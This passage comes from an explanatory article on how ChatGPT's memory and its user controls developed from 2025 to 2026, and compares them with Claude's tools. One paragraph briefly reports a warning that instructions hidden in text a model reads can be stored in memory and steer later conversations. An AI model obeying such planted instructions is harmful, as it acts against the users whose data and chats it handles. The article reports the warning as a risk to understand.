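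Willison had a good reason to leave memory on, since the default settings let him see how the feature behaved. But the profile in his context was his own, so his answers still weren't the ones a regular user would get. Saved memories also had a separate setting, so he could have turned the feature off and kept the notes he was happy with, losing only the profile and the recent chats.

### Taylor's case for switching memory off

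Mike Taylor, who has a background in internet marketing, turned memory off. In *Why I Turned Off ChatGPT’s Memory*, Taylor (2026) compares this to marketers checking a client's Google ranking in a private browser window. Google personalizes its results, so a marketer who often clicks on a client's site will see it ranked first, while strangers may not. Taylor wanted ChatGPT's answers to depend only on context he had carefully chosen, so that he knew how it had reached them. He also mentions that his Spotify account recommends both Rage Against the Machine and the *KPop Demon Hunters* soundtrack because his six-year-old daughter uses it too.

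Taylor uses the term "context rot" for the buildup of stale preferences, errors and contradictions in a model's memory. Kate Lee's introduction to the essay mentions two of his examples. In one, ChatGPT tried to make a basic website feature "as dope as possible" because of a Kanye West quotation in his custom instructions. This is weak evidence against memory, since users write their custom instructions themselves. In the other, its advice on barbecue ribs seemed tailored to his zip code in Hoboken, New Jersey. As with Willison's Half Moon Bay sign, the app may have supplied a location without using memory.

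Taylor and Willison had nearly the same complaint but made different choices. Taylor wanted answers free of his own history, while Willison wanted to see what ordinary users see. Taylor accepted that memory might be worth the loss of control for most people.

### Memory inside projects

Willison said he would like the option of a memory that stayed inside a ChatGPT "project". Projects already existed, and they group chats together and give them their own custom instructions and documents.

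His example was learning woodworking. He would create a project and tell ChatGPT to act as an expert woodworking pangolin, with "plenty of pangolin cultural tropes". He would build up a history of conversations with his "pangolin pal", and none of it would affect his chats about other interests. He suggested either one setting for the whole project or a checkbox on each new chat.

OpenAI released project-only memory on 22 August 2025. With this setting, ChatGPT can use other chats in the same project but not saved memories from outside it, and chats outside the project can't draw on anything in it. Willison called it the feature he had "most wanted" from ChatGPT's memory and said it looked like exactly what he had described in May. If memory caused the Half Moon Bay sign to appear in the dog picture, making the picture in a new project with this setting should have prevented it.

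The setting works only if users sort their conversations in advance, and chats outside such projects still contribute to the general profile. For the first year, users could choose it only when they created a project. On 14 August 2026 OpenAI began letting them change it later, unless they had shared the project. Users can't use ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026 as an agent for longer tasks, in projects with the setting turned on.

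Regular chats still had no checkbox of the kind Willison suggested. The nearest equivalent was for temporary chats, which don't create or update memories. From 27 August 2026, OpenAI let users choose before the first message whether a temporary chat would draw on all of their existing memories or none.

### The comparison with Claude

On 12 September 2025, Willison compared ChatGPT's memory with Claude's, using Khemani's research on both. At the time, Claude started every conversation without any information about the user. When the user asked it to recall something, it could search past chats for relevant passages with the "conversation_search" tool or fetch the latest conversations with "recent_chats". Willison confirmed this by asking Claude for the names and descriptions of its tools.

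Claude's interface displayed each use of these tools, so users could see when and how Claude used their old chats. Willison said this helped address his "big complaint" about ChatGPT, that he couldn't tell what went into the context. Claude's design also dealt with his worry that chats about dogs in pelican costumes would affect his work, because past chats stayed out of a work session unless he asked for them.

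By then he also worried less that the model's mistakes would carry over into new ChatGPT chats, because Khemani had found that only the user's messages did.

Willison soon updated the comparison to cover the editable summary that Anthropic had just announced for business customers. This version also kept a separate memory for each project, which addressed his complaint about mixing subjects, but conversations no longer started blank as they did in the design he had just described.

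### From October 2025 to May 2026

OpenAI next changed saved memories, the older feature that Willison had been content with. From 15 October 2025, ChatGPT could rank a user's saved memories by how recent they were and how often the user discussed the subject, and move the less important ones into the background. Users could see and change the ranking, restore earlier versions of their memories or turn off automatic ranking.

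Later that month Willison quoted, without comment, a warning from Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. If a system stores such instructions in its memory, they can affect later conversations. Clearing the memory removes them, but also removes everything useful. The passage is about AI systems in general, so it isn't evidence of an attack on ChatGPT's memory.

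In his latest post on the subject, from 1 March 2026, he observed that Anthropic's "import your memories to Claude" feature, for people switching from another chatbot, "is a prompt". The user pastes it into the old chatbot, which is supposed to print every stored memory and anything else it has learned from past conversations. The prompt includes instructions to use the user's own words where possible, not to summarize, and finally to confirm that the list is complete.

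This is much like the prompt Willison had used to print his profile, and it carries the same risk of invented or missing entries. Asking the model to confirm that it left nothing out adds little, because the confirmation comes from the same model that may have made the omission.

On 5 May 2026 OpenAI introduced Sources, an icon below an answer that opens a list of the past chats, saved memories and custom instructions that helped personalize it. For Plus and Pro subscribers, the same update let ChatGPT also draw on saved files and emails from a connected Gmail account. Willison had complained about ChatGPT using his past chats, but it could now also use messages that other people had written to the user.

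### The redesign of June 2026

OpenAI began releasing a new memory system on 4 June 2026, starting with Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Dreaming* is named after the background process that compiles and revises what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI described the chat-history memory of April 2025 as the first version of dreaming. That version supplemented saved memories and, according to OpenAI, was never good enough to work alone, but the new version could replace them.

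OpenAI mainly argued that saved memories go out of date, as Khemani's note about Bengaluru had. If a user mentioned a July trip to Singapore, dreaming would later revise the note to say the user went there in July 2026, and ChatGPT would go back to suggesting restaurants near home. OpenAI also argued that people shouldn't have to repeat themselves or ask ChatGPT to remember things. Its example was an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for "my photography setup" and gets advice suited to their camera and housing.

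The redesign added a memory summary, a page that Willison had lacked in 2025. It describes the user in prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can type corrections or highlight a passage and change it. Those who preferred the old list of notes could switch back to it in the settings.

OpenAI tested ChatGPT's memory on recalling facts, following preferences and staying current as time passes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that factual recall succeeded 41.5% of the time in the 2024 system, 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The failure rate therefore nearly halved each time. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the same recall figures for 2025 and 2026 and describes the tests as internal. Between 2025 and 2026, the score for following preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, and the score for staying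 current rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

These are large gains, but they have little to do with Willison's complaint. In the recall test, OpenAI used prompts that required a fact about the user, and rewarded the model for using it correctly. Willison was worried about prompts where the model should ignore what it knows about him. The preference test may have covered part of this, since OpenAI's examples of preferences include "don't bring up Stan again". But a user has to think to give such an instruction, and Willison could hardly have predicted that he needed to tell ChatGPT not to add a sign.

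Amanda Caswell reviewed the redesign for Tom's Guide in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. She left the feature on and thought most people should too, because it saved them from repeating themselves. However, she found the new memory harder to audit than the old list. Users can quickly spot a wrong fact they stated themselves, but a wrong assumption ChatGPT has made about them is much harder to notice and can shape later answers. She advised readers to check the summary for errors from time to time.

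### What each control does

By late October 2026, users had many more controls than the two options Willison had found. The table draws on OpenAI's release notes, *Memory in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Some controls depend on the user's plan and region.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | Stops ChatGPT from using memory to personalize answers | Past chats remain, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on |
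| Chat-history memory off | Schedules information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The original chats and the saved memories remain |
| "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often | The chat, file or email it came from remains |
| Sources | Lists material that helped personalize an answer | The list may be incomplete, and users see it only after the answer |
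| Project-only memory | Keeps a project's chats separate from all others | Chats within the project can still influence one another |
| Temporary chat with "Unpersonalized" selected | Uses no memories, custom instructions or plugins, and creates no memories | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days, and saving the chat makes it available to memory |

OpenAI says that even with memory turned off, ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety in "rare, high-risk situations". This also applies to unpersonalized temporary chats.

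The unpersonalized temporary chat is the most convenient choice for a single experiment like Willison's photo test, because it leaves the rest of the account unchanged. OpenAI doesn't list location among the things this option excludes, so a tester would still have to check whether ChatGPT has access to the user's location.

OpenAI says that the memory summary and Sources are both incomplete. The summary may omit details that are less relevant, come from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually, or are "unsuitable for the summary". OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. ChatGPT may therefore remember details that a user would object to but can't see in the summary.

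### Removing a single fact

Deleting something from memory can take several steps. Suppose the hiker from the earlier example wants ChatGPT to forget her sore knee. According to OpenAI's instructions, she has to:

1. Delete it from the memory summary, and from her saved memories if it appears there.
2. Delete every chat in which she mentioned it, including archived chats.
3. Delete any file that mentions it, such as a letter from her physiotherapist.
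4. Disconnect her email if it contains messages about the knee.

The changes may not take effect immediately, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. A saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted.

The second step casts doubt on Willison's archiving tip, because users wouldn't need to delete archived chats if archiving were enough to keep them out of memory. Willison didn't report testing the tip, and said only that keeping chats out of memory "appears to be" one of the main reasons to archive them. OpenAI's instructions date from more than a year after his post, so he may have been right in May 2025, but a user in late 2026 shouldn't rely on archiving.

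Locked chats, which OpenAI introduced on 20 October 2026, are closer to what Willison wanted. They hide a conversation behind a PIN or the device's own authentication, and messages sent while the chat is locked don't personalize regular chats. Locking doesn't erase what ChatGPT has already remembered from the conversation, so a user who doesn't want a message to affect regular chats has to lock the chat before sending it.

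Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*, which collects OpenAI's updates, lists no changes to the memory controls in the following weeks, up to 2 December 2026. It does list account switching on phones, announced on 30 October, which lets a user stay signed in to two accounts with separate memories. Someone who tests models could reserve one account for experiments, but would need to turn memory off there too, or earlier experiments would influence later ones.
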